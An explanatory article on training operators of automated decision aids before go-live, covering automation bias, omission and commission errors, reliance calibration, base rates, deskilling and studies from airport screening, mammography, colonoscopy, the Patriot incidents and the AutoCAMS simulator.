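# Training operators before an automated decision aid goes live, and whether it can be done without interrupting live work

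## What a decision aid is and why its operators need training

An automated decision aid is a system that alerts a person to something, suggests a diagnosis or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to that person, who is called its operator. Airports, hospitals, cockpits and power stations all use such systems. Most operators know their trade long before the aid arrives, but they cannot know how often this particular aid is wrong, on what sort of case, or how much checking it leaves them to do. An employer who wants them to know this in time has to train them before go-live, which is when they first use the aid in live work. Live work is work whose decisions affect real people, cases or equipment. It usually continues while operators are being trained, and it needs the same people and often the same machines as the training.

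At an airport checkpoint, a security officer called a screener looks at an X-ray image of each cabin bag and decides whether the bag is harmless or needs a second search, typically a test for traces of explosive and a search by hand. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) describes newer scanners that also analyse the image and mark anything that might be an explosive. Such a scanner is one example of a decision aid. The screener is its operator, and every passenger's bag is live work, unlike a stored image of a bag on a classroom computer. If the scanner diverted bags by itself, with nobody to clear or hold them, it would no longer be a decision aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a medical system of this kind, which tests people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the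 images.

European rules in force in 2019 already required screeners to complete at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing every six months. But Chavaillaz and colleagues point out that the training software typically shows bags without automatic marks, while the most recent machines draw a red rectangle around a possible threat. A screener can therefore be very good at recognising a bomb in an image but have no practice in interpreting a rectangle or the absence of one.

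### Alerts, recommendations and the errors they produce

Decision aids alert operators to something that needs attention, and they recommend a diagnosis or a response. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) studied an aid that did both. Participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, the aid raised a master alarm and displayed a diagnosis and a sequence of repair steps, which the participants had to carry out themselves. The explosives scanner mainly alerts, though a mark on the image also works as a recommendation to hold the bag.

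The alerting function can lead to omission errors, in which the operator fails to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose the scanner fails to mark a bag that contains an explosive. A screener who is used to seeing a rectangle whenever something is wrong looks at the image more briefly and clears the bag. When the aid also recommends an action, the operator may follow its advice when it is wrong, which is called a commission error. For example, the scanner marks a block of cheese, and the screener holds the bag even though the image shows fairly plainly that it is cheese. At a checkpoint this wastes a few minutes, but in a hospital or a control room it can mean a needless biopsy, or a repair to the wrong valve while the real fault gets worse.

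In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in one experiment. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions on which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six more. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

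Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. The aid led to roughly eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it did not. A more accurate aid would improve that balance, and so would training that helped operators catch more of its mistakes.

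### Why operators stop checking

In research on automation, complacency means checking an aid's output less than one should, given its known fallibility. Experimenters can measure this behaviour. Bahner and colleagues, for example, recorded which readings their participants called up before accepting a diagnosis and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. Automation bias is the wider tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence, and it appears as omission and commission errors.

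The two usually occur together, but not always. Near the end of the spacecraft experiment, the aid gave one false diagnosis, and 74% of the 23 participants acted on it. About four in five of those had skipped some of the readings that would have exposed the mistake. The others, only a handful of people, had called up every relevant reading and accepted the diagnosis anyway, so telling them to check more would not have helped.

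Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that the word "complacency" blames operators for what is often a fault of the tool or of working conditions. They had studied a computer tool that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, and found that it increased some readers' errors on some cases, even though readers reported mistrusting it. One explanation they offer is that a tool set to miss very little will also mark many harmless spots. Checking these takes time and attention away from the rest of the image, so a reader can miss a cancer without trusting the tool at all. Too much trust doesn't easily explain the behaviour of Skitka's students either. They relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability in announcing events, putting it at about 81% when it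 was really 94%.

This objection seems right, and it limits what to expect from training. A course cannot recover the time a screener loses to false alarms. A review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although training can reduce some of the errors.

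### Experienced operators and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether long experience protects an operator from bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard grading of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

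| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the three groups of readers performed almost equally well when the advice was good. When it was bad, the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, did more than twice as well as the beginners but still got fewer than half of the images right.

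The percentages do not carry over to a working clinic. This is an older study, and the researchers supplied the suggestions that the readers believed came from a new AI product. Sánchez adds that a system in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that nothing depended on the readings. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported another limitation: the radiologists never read the images without suggestions, so nobody can say how many of the 12 they would have misjudged unaided. The suggestions for the ten opening images were also all correct, which prepared the readers poorly for the wrong ones that followed.

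A newer experiment, reported by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) in *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with the tool. The researchers had deliberately loaded the set with the tool's mistakes. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers made more omission errors when using it, and their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Where the tool marked healthy tissue, however, the readers did slightly better with it, correctly passing 39% of those cases, up from 21%. This suggests that training has to deal with missed cancers and false marks separately.

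### Appropriate reliance

Training should teach operators appropriate reliance, which means accepting the aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. Teaching operators to distrust their aids would be a mistake, because operators who reject good advice lose the benefits of the aid. Those benefits can be large. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the reading workload by 44%.

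| | Bag contains an explosive | Bag is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Scanner marks the bag** | Holding it is right; clearing it is under-reliance | Clearing it is right; holding it is a commission error |
| **Scanner does not mark the bag** | Holding it is right; clearing it because there was no mark is an omission error | Clearing it is right; holding it costs a needless search |

The most dangerous case of under-reliance, in the top left cell, is ignoring a true alarm, and it happens easily. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, had 122 airport screeners do a simulated X-ray task with an explosives detector of varying quality. When the detector gave false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, and only three in ten alarms were genuine, the screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets,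 which the researchers call a cry-wolf effect. The share of genuine alarms must be far lower at a real checkpoint, where bombs are extremely rare. Hügli and colleagues advise giving operators clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of the alarms are genuine.

Something similar happens in live medical work. According to the trade site DOTmed, radiologists in a screening trial of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital called back 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

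It can be hard to judge whether such rejections are mistakes. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) gave past British cases to pairs of readers who settled disagreements between a human reader and an AI tool. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or went on to develop it. Under-reliance may not explain all of these decisions, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women for whom the researchers knew where the cancer lay. A careful reader who inspected the mark in those cases would have found nothing there. The same pairs also rejected many false recalls, which raised the share of healthy women correctly not recalled from 88.2% to 96.8%. Neither general trust in the tool nor general scepticism would have got all of these cases right, so the operator has to judge each piece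 of advice without yet knowing whether it is correct.

### Three ways training can interrupt live work

Operators need to practise that judgement before go-live, and practice takes resources. A manager who asks whether training can go ahead "without interrupting live work" may mean any of three things.

Training may interrupt live work by taking staff away from it. While a screener is in a classroom, a colleague has to cover the checkpoint or the queue grows.

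Training may interrupt live work by tying up equipment. If trainees practise on a baggage scanner, passengers' bags have to go through another one. Software can cause the same problem when a practice session locks out its ordinary users.

Training material can also harm people who had no part in the training, because practice requires invented or past cases, and these can affect real decisions. A screener might stop a passenger over a threat that exists only in an exercise or, much worse, mistake a real bomb for part of the exercise. In a hospital, an invented test result might end up in a real patient's record.

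The answer can differ for each. Practice at a desk computer leaves the scanner in service but takes the screener off the lane. Practice images shown on a working scanner would leave both in place, but would mix invented bags with the real ones the screener is judging. A supplier who promises training "without disruption" may mean only one of the three, and the buyer should ask which.

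## Working out what operators must learn

The disruption that training causes to live work depends partly on how much operators have to learn. In *Training People to Use Automation*, a guide from the US Army Research Institute, Barnett observes that training on automated systems is often minimal and tends to describe the controls and displays without explaining how best to use the system. Operators with only that kind of training can work the aid but have little idea when to doubt it. To find out what else they need, someone has to review their decisions one by one before writing the course.

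### Going through the decisions

The analysis takes four steps. List the decisions that the aid touches. For each decision, write down the ways the aid can be wrong. Then write down what evidence the operator could use to check it, and what the operator should do if the aid fails or the evidence doesn't settle the matter. For the baggage scanner that marks possible explosives, the result might look like this:

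| Decision | How the aid can be wrong | Evidence for checking it | What the screener does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to clear an unmarked bag | It has missed an explosive | The X-ray image: shapes, densities, wires | Holds the bag if anything in it remains unexplained |
| Whether to hold a marked bag | It has marked something harmless, or marked the wrong object in a dangerous bag | The object inside the rectangle, then the rest of the image | Follows the airport's rule for alarms, usually a second search |
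| Whether to carry on as normal | Its detection software has stopped working | A status light, or a test object that it ought to mark | Reports the fault and screens without marks, at a slower pace |

Planners easily forget that the aid may stop working. If the screen looks the same when the software has crashed as when it has found nothing, a screener may keep clearing bags for an hour, believing the machine has examined them.

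The supplier should have test results for the aid, and working operators know what turns up in the bags, so the two should fill in the table together. The table will still be incomplete. In *Patriot Wars*, a study of an air defence system, Hawley (2017) warns that developers often fail to foresee the operational problems their systems create. First-time users should therefore expect to spend time finding out what the system can really do, and the employer should revise the table as they learn.

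The evidence column needs the closest checking, because evidence is useful only if it can show that the aid is wrong. The students in Skitka's flight experiment had gauges that were always right. If an operator's gauge and alarm depend on the same faulty sensor, however, the two will agree even though both are wrong. No course can teach operators to catch an error if they have no independent evidence of it. The employer then has to change the equipment or the procedure, for instance by adding another source of information or sending every such case for a second examination.

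The completed table also yields a list of what to teach. Before go-live, an operator should know:

- what the aid can and cannot detect
- how often it errs, and in which situations
- how to verify its output in the time available
- how to override it, and how to report its errors
- how to do the job without it.

To override the aid, operators need to know more than which button to press. A screener who holds a bag the aid has not marked is delaying the queue on personal judgement alone, and needs to know beforehand that the supervisor will accept this. Operators' reports of the aid's errors matter because the employer may have no other record of them.

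### What to conclude from the aid's error rates

A supplier typically states what share of threats the aid detects and how often it gives a false alarm. Operators can badly misread both figures. Suppose an aid examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real threats. It detects 90% of the threats and gives a false alarm on 5% of the harmless cases.

| | Real threats | Harmless cases | Total | Share that are real threats |
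|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15%, or about 1 in 6.5 |
| **No alarm** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 0.1%, or about 1 in 940 |
| **All cases** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

The 90% is a share of the threats, not of the alarms, and 85% of the alarms are false. Harmless cases so outnumber threats that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the threats do. The 90% is easily misread as meaning that nine alarms in ten are genuine.

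Operators should learn that any one of the 585 alarms is probably false but still needs a proper check. A case with an alarm is about 15 times as likely to be a threat as a case picked at random. Any ten alarms in a row have about a 19% chance of all being false, so such a run is normal and doesn't show that the aid has broken down or that the operator can ignore the next alarm. If operators ignored half of the true alarms, as the airport screeners studied by Hügli and colleagues did with difficult targets, they would let through 45 threats that the aid had found, compared with the 10 that the aid itself misses.

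In the 9,415 silent cases, silence is good evidence that a case is harmless, since it cuts the chance of a threat from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. But all ten missed threats are among these cases, and only the operator's own search can find them. If that search takes ten seconds a case, operators will spend about 26 hours on the silent cases to find ten threats at most. This is clearly worthwhile if the threats are bombs, but may not be if they are minor paperwork errors. The employer should decide how thorough the search needs to be and tell operators, because operators left to themselves will probably search less and less as the silent cases keep turning out to be harmless.

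Overall accuracy is a poor guide to what operators must learn. The aid in the example is right in 9,495 of 10,000 cases, or about 95%. A device that never gave an alarm would be right in 9,900, but it would be useless because it would miss all 100 cases that need one.

The share of genuine alarms also depends on how common threats are, even if the aid stays the same. With one threat in 10,000 cases, only about one alarm in 560 would be genuine. If half of the cases were threats, as might happen in a practice set, about 95% of alarms would be genuine. Trainees who practised on that set would learn to believe every alarm, then find that almost all alarms in live work were false. A course can use extra threats to save time, but the instructor has to tell trainees this and give them the figures to expect in live work.

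Operators are unlikely to work out these figures from experience. Someone who handles 200 cases a shift will see about twelve alarms, two of them genuine, and the aid will miss one threat every five shifts or so. Unless somebody discovers that threat later, the operator never learns of the miss. Even an operator who knows the truth about every case can misjudge the aid from a small number of them, because it has about a 35% chance of catching all of the first ten threats it meets. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), an experiment on how well users judge reliability, varied how much users saw of an aid and how obvious its errors were. A trainer can control both conditions, and can also tell operators the measured error rates.

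Telling operators how reliable an aid is probably won't be enough. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. With the aid, they always did worse than they could have by making the best possible use of it, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The researchers concluded that people fail to rely on an aid more as it gets better or as they need it more. This was a laboratory task, so professionals may behave differently. But the result is a reason to retrain operators when an upgrade makes an aid more accurate, even though an employer might assume that such an upgrade needs no training.

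### Knowing which cases to doubt

An average error rate also does little to help an operator judge a particular case. Suppose the 100 threats in the example include 80 of a common type, of which the aid detects 78, and 20 of an unusual type, of which it detects 12. The aid still detects 90% overall, but eight of its ten misses are of the unusual type. An operator who knows this can look for that type in the cases the aid does not flag, instead of searching equally hard for everything. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, a 2006 experiment with instructor pilots and an aid for detecting ice on aircraft, starts from the premise that operators who know only a system's overall reliability cannot decide in each case whether to follow its advice.

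In *Trust in Decision Aids* (1998), Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman argued that too much trust and too little trust both stem from users not understanding the conditions under which the aid does well or badly. They modelled trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the aid will be right in the present circumstances, an estimate that should rise or fall as the user learns more about the situation. On this view, a course should teach operators to recognise the circumstances that affect the aid's accuracy, rather than try to make them generally more trusting or more sceptical. The paper derives this training from a model, which is weaker support than a trial showing that the training works.

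Lee and See (2004) similarly argued in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people come to trust machines, that trust should be specific, matching what one part of a system can do at a particular moment. They also cited an experiment that casts doubt on whether training should target general attitudes. In one condition, people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for people who seemed less prone to it. This suggests that an employer who gave extra warnings to the apparently complacent staff would have chosen the wrong people.

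Lee and See recommend that training cover an automated system's purpose (what its designers built it for), process (how it arrives at its output) and performance (how well it has done and in which conditions). Performance is the most obviously useful, but an operator who knows how an aid works can sometimes predict an error that nobody has yet recorded. If an aid judges each X-ray image separately, for example, an operator can infer that it will not detect a change since last year's image. Lee and See add that supplying this information does not by itself produce appropriate trust, since people also judge by analogy and feeling.

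For *Hello AI* (2019), an early study of what operators want to know, Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides an explanation of each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and limitations, what its makers had designed it to optimise, and its point of view. By point of view they meant the kind of thing they would know about a colleague whose second opinion they sought. Pathologists differ in how readily they assign a cancer to a more serious grade, and a doctor who knows that a colleague grades severely can allow for it. Doctors could do the same with an AI system if they were told how severely it grades.

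Five years later, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed twelve health professionals and four students about how they would like to be introduced to such a system. They too wanted more than accuracy figures. They asked for benchmarks to compare the figures with, an account of the practical benefits, and a chance to try the system out. Operators may not think to ask about a failure they have never imagined, so their requests can add to the list from the task analysis but cannot replace it.

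Writing the answers down can also improve the aid. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team prepared onboarding materials (structured teaching before the first case) for a medical AI assistant. Preparing them changed the team's understanding of what users needed and led it to revise how it developed and assessed the underlying model. An employer who asks for these answers early, while the supplier can still change the aid, may have less to teach. A later section covers how best to teach an AI system's weak spots.

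### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and computers to identify and shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, took part in the Army Research Laboratory's investigation of the incidents and blames them partly on how the Army trained its crews.

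In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it, so it is a decision aid in the ordinary sense. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. That stretches the definition, but the crew must still judge, in less time, whether the computer has identified the target correctly.

The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second check before any further launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare.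 Because the system was still in automatic mode, one of the ready launchers fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F-18 instead.

According to Hawley, the director either didn't know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A course that worked through the director's decisions, as in the table above, would have had to cover what happens in each mode when someone gives that order. The Army's training before the war was short for such a complex system and concentrated instead on certifying crews for duty. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking and problem solving. If a crew performed the drills correctly, instructors took that as proof it was ready, and the Army expected crews to trust the system without question.

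The crews might also have benefited from knowing that engineers had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among many aircraft, where the computer is far more likely to misidentify an object. This is knowledge of a system's purpose in Lee and See's sense, and it would have given a crew reason to doubt a sudden missile track.

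It's less clear that better training would have saved the aircraft. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, and he puts much of the blame on the design. The automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. He also thinks people are very poor at watching a reliable system for hours and then stepping in within moments, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be. The case does show fairly well that a crew can pass every test and still be unable to supervise the system if the tests cover only routines.

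The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and it teaches trainees to confirm or refute the system's identification of a target by querying it, but it has not made the courses much longer. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when operators met unscripted situations they had not trained for. Rehearsing past accidents can itself become a rote drill, and Hawley would rather train operators on a range of difficult cases. A later section covers experiments on practising with an aid's failures.

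Barnett proposes an order for teaching all this. New users should begin with tasks on which the aid obviously helps them, so that they don't reject it, and then learn its other functions. Instructors should introduce its limitations and make it fail only once users depend on it. Barnett bases this sequence on research into attitudes and does not report a test of it. The sequence seems sensible for staff who are reluctant to use an aid at all. The danger is that an employer who is short of time will stop halfway and put operators to work after they have learned to rely on the aid but before they have learned when not to.

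### Keeping the skill to work without the aid

Operators still need their original skill when the aid is out of order and whenever they check its output. A screener who can't recognise a bomb in an unmarked image can't tell that the aid should have drawn a rectangle around it. Operators may lose this skill once the aid is in use.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the tool, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The margin of error around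 this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so nobody assigned patients or periods at random. The effect may have come from differences between the patients examined without AI and the earlier ones, from the season, or from some other change at the clinics. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences the clinics had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

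A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that rise disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

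Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients during the same months they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using the aid. The Norwegian trial was also too small to exclude a loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows for a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

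Neither study tested whether practice prevents the loss, so the benefit of practising without the aid is only an inference. The Polish doctors still did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after its introduction, so if their decline is real, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice may have to be deliberate, on cases with known answers, so that operators find out what they missed. Barnett recommends that follow-on training concentrate on skills that people seldom use or easily forget. An employer should also test operators without the aid shortly before go-live and keep the results, because it cannot measure their pre-aid performance later.

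## Letting trainees experience the aid's failures

An instructor can warn trainees that an aid sometimes fails, or make it fail during practice. A warning takes a minute, but staging failures requires practice cases with known answers, a way to display them and someone to explain what went wrong, so operators spend more hours away from live work. Those extra hours are worthwhile only if operators who have seen the aid fail behave differently from those who have only been told that it can. Most of the direct evidence comes from one research group in Berlin, which studied the question with a simulated spacecraft.

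### The AutoCAMS simulator

AutoCAMS is the simulated spacecraft life-support system from the first section. Its five subsystems control things like oxygen and pressure, and normally run by themselves. Sometimes a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor breaks. The operator then has to identify the cause and order the right repair, which takes 60 seconds, and control the affected subsystem by hand until it is fixed.

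The aid's alarm function signals faults, and its diagnostic function identifies the cause and lists the repair steps. Operators can check both against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers have a record of every check. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. Operators also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the aid competes with other work.

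### Practising with missed faults or false diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues tested practice in which the aid missed some faults. Their participants, all engineering students, spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day they learned to use it in three 20-minute practice units, which contained ten faults in total. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and failed to announce two of the ten faults for the other half. The second group wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had done, so that they could not overlook the aid's failures.

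Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes and encountered 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the aid's first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at its second miss | 22% | 18% |
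| Commission errors at its false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were small, but a gap of eight of ten against two of eleven at the first miss is unlikely to be chance. The gap disappeared at the second miss because the students who had only heard a warning improved. They had probably learned from the first miss what the others had already learned in practice.

In live work, they would have learned that lesson from a real fault. Staging failures in training lets operators make their first mistake where it harms nobody. This advantage may well be greater in live work than in AutoCAMS, because a fault in AutoCAMS soon drives the readings far out of range and the operator can see that something went wrong. A radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for years, and may repeat the mistake in the meantime.

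Practice with missed faults had no visible effect on how the students handled diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. The students who later caught the false diagnosis had already been more thorough during the nine faults that the aid handled correctly, opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted the false diagnosis.

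A companion experiment with 24 participants, also published in 2008, staged false diagnoses in training instead. Participants who had experienced them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only heard that the aid might fail. But Bahner and colleagues point out that the first group did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the participants followed a false diagnosis in the test. That is about five people, too few to show whether the training prevented any errors.

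The two experiments suggest that practice with one kind of failure protects only against that kind. Baggage screeners trained only on false alarms, for example, might carefully inspect every rectangle the aid draws and still clear a bomb it failed to mark. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of each of the aid's functions.

This lesson rests partly on effects that did not appear in an experiment with 23 people, and an experiment that small can easily miss a moderate effect. The lesson also contradicts an older study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust of one function spread to others. Better support comes from a later experiment in which people trained with one of three versions of an aid, which either worked properly, misdiagnosed faults or missed them. A week later, everyone faced both a miss and a misdiagnosis during a three-hour test. People who had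 trained with missed faults were very likely to rely on the aid when its diagnosis was wrong.

### Trust recovers but checking continues

How long the benefit lasts matters to an employer because an aid may work correctly for weeks between failures. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, proposed that each correct diagnosis raises operators' trust in the aid and makes checking seem less worth the effort. Skipping a check usually does no harm, so operators skip more. They also proposed that a failure has a much stronger effect in the opposite direction.

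They tested this with 88 engineering students, using a version of the aid that carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. All the students had learned to diagnose faults by hand, had passed a test of that skill and had heard a warning to cross-check the aid. For half of them, it gave a false diagnosis at the very start of the session. It then diagnosed either five or twenty faults correctly before giving every student a false diagnosis at the end. These are the numbers who accepted that last one:

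| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **No earlier failure** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| **One false diagnosis at the start** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students without an early failure, 20% made the commission error, compared with 4.5% of those who had experienced one. This is the best evidence that a single staged failure can prevent errors as well as increase checking, but it is thin. If one more student with an early failure had accepted the last diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. Manzey and colleagues report on the same 88 students again in their 2012 paper, so the two publications count as one result.

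Trust fell sharply after the early false diagnosis, and it took about 20 correct ones to restore it. Over two hours of work, students who had experienced that failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference was small because nearly all the students checked nearly everything, but it appeared in every half-hour block and did not shrink as trust returned. The additional checking took no measurable extra time.

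A supervisor who wants to know whether training is still working should look at what operators check, because their answers about trust can mislead. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) offers a reason: trust influences whether people intend to rely on a system, but what they do also depends on factors such as saving time and reducing workload. Operators may check an aid they trust out of habit, or skip checking one they distrust because a queue is forming.

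### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

The first section mentioned participants who accepted a false diagnosis even after opening every relevant reading. Manzey and colleagues examined this behaviour in an experiment with 56 students, of whom 42 used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. With the aid, almost 100% of diagnoses were correct, compared with about 91% without it. When the aid then gave its first false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, although 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

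Eleven of those 18 opened every reading that contradicted the aid. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who accepted the false diagnosis spent no longer than they did when the aid was right.

The researchers stopped the simulation once each of the 88 students had decided whether to accept the aid's last diagnosis, which was false, and asked what the readings had shown. Five of the eleven who accepted it had opened all the readings needed to check it, but four of these five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could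 not say why.

These students would have looked careful in a log of their clicks. Likewise, a screener can look inside every rectangle and see only what the rectangle leads them to expect. An exercise could deal with this by stopping after a decision and asking the trainee what the evidence showed, much as the researchers did. They used the questions to measure attention, so a further study would have to test whether such questions also improve it.

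Operators are also more likely to skip a check that takes effort. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, students opened 97.6% of the readings they needed when two were enough to complete the check. When they also had to operate a control and watch what happened, they completed 91.1% of the steps, and those with the most automated version skipped the most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help and corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A course should therefore include some failures that only the slow check will reveal, because operators are otherwise likely to practise only the quick one.

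### Does other research contradict these results?

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, which seems to rule all of this out. Manzey, who led the Berlin research, co-wrote the review.

The review's conclusion is consistent with the Berlin results if "prevent" means eliminate. Training made errors less frequent, but two of the eleven students who had practised with missed faults still overlooked the first one in the test, and two of the 44 who had encountered an early false diagnosis accepted another. The results would count against the conclusion if it meant that training has no effect, but Manzey does not seem to have read it that way. His 2012 paper cites the review when it suggests that trainers consider giving operators practical experience of failures.

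The review's other point about training, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, also fits the Berlin results. The longer operators work with an aid that never fails, the more reason they have to stop checking it. Extending a course from one day to three without adding any failures may therefore make the problem worse.

A crew experiment that Skitka describes in the NASA report is harder to reconcile with Berlin. It used the simulated aircraft described in the first section, with 48 students flying alone and 96 in pairs. Again the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Before flying, some students were told that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. The rest were also told that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

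Students who had learned about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students told that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. A short explanation therefore cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary briefing. It had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment. Neither adding a second crew member nor showing the word "Verify" with every instruction reduced either kind of error.

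The reduction after training was almost certainly in commission errors. The NASA report includes the group averages, and the journal article that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 reports the same result. A conference abstract that appears to describe the same student experiment instead reports fewer omission errors after training.

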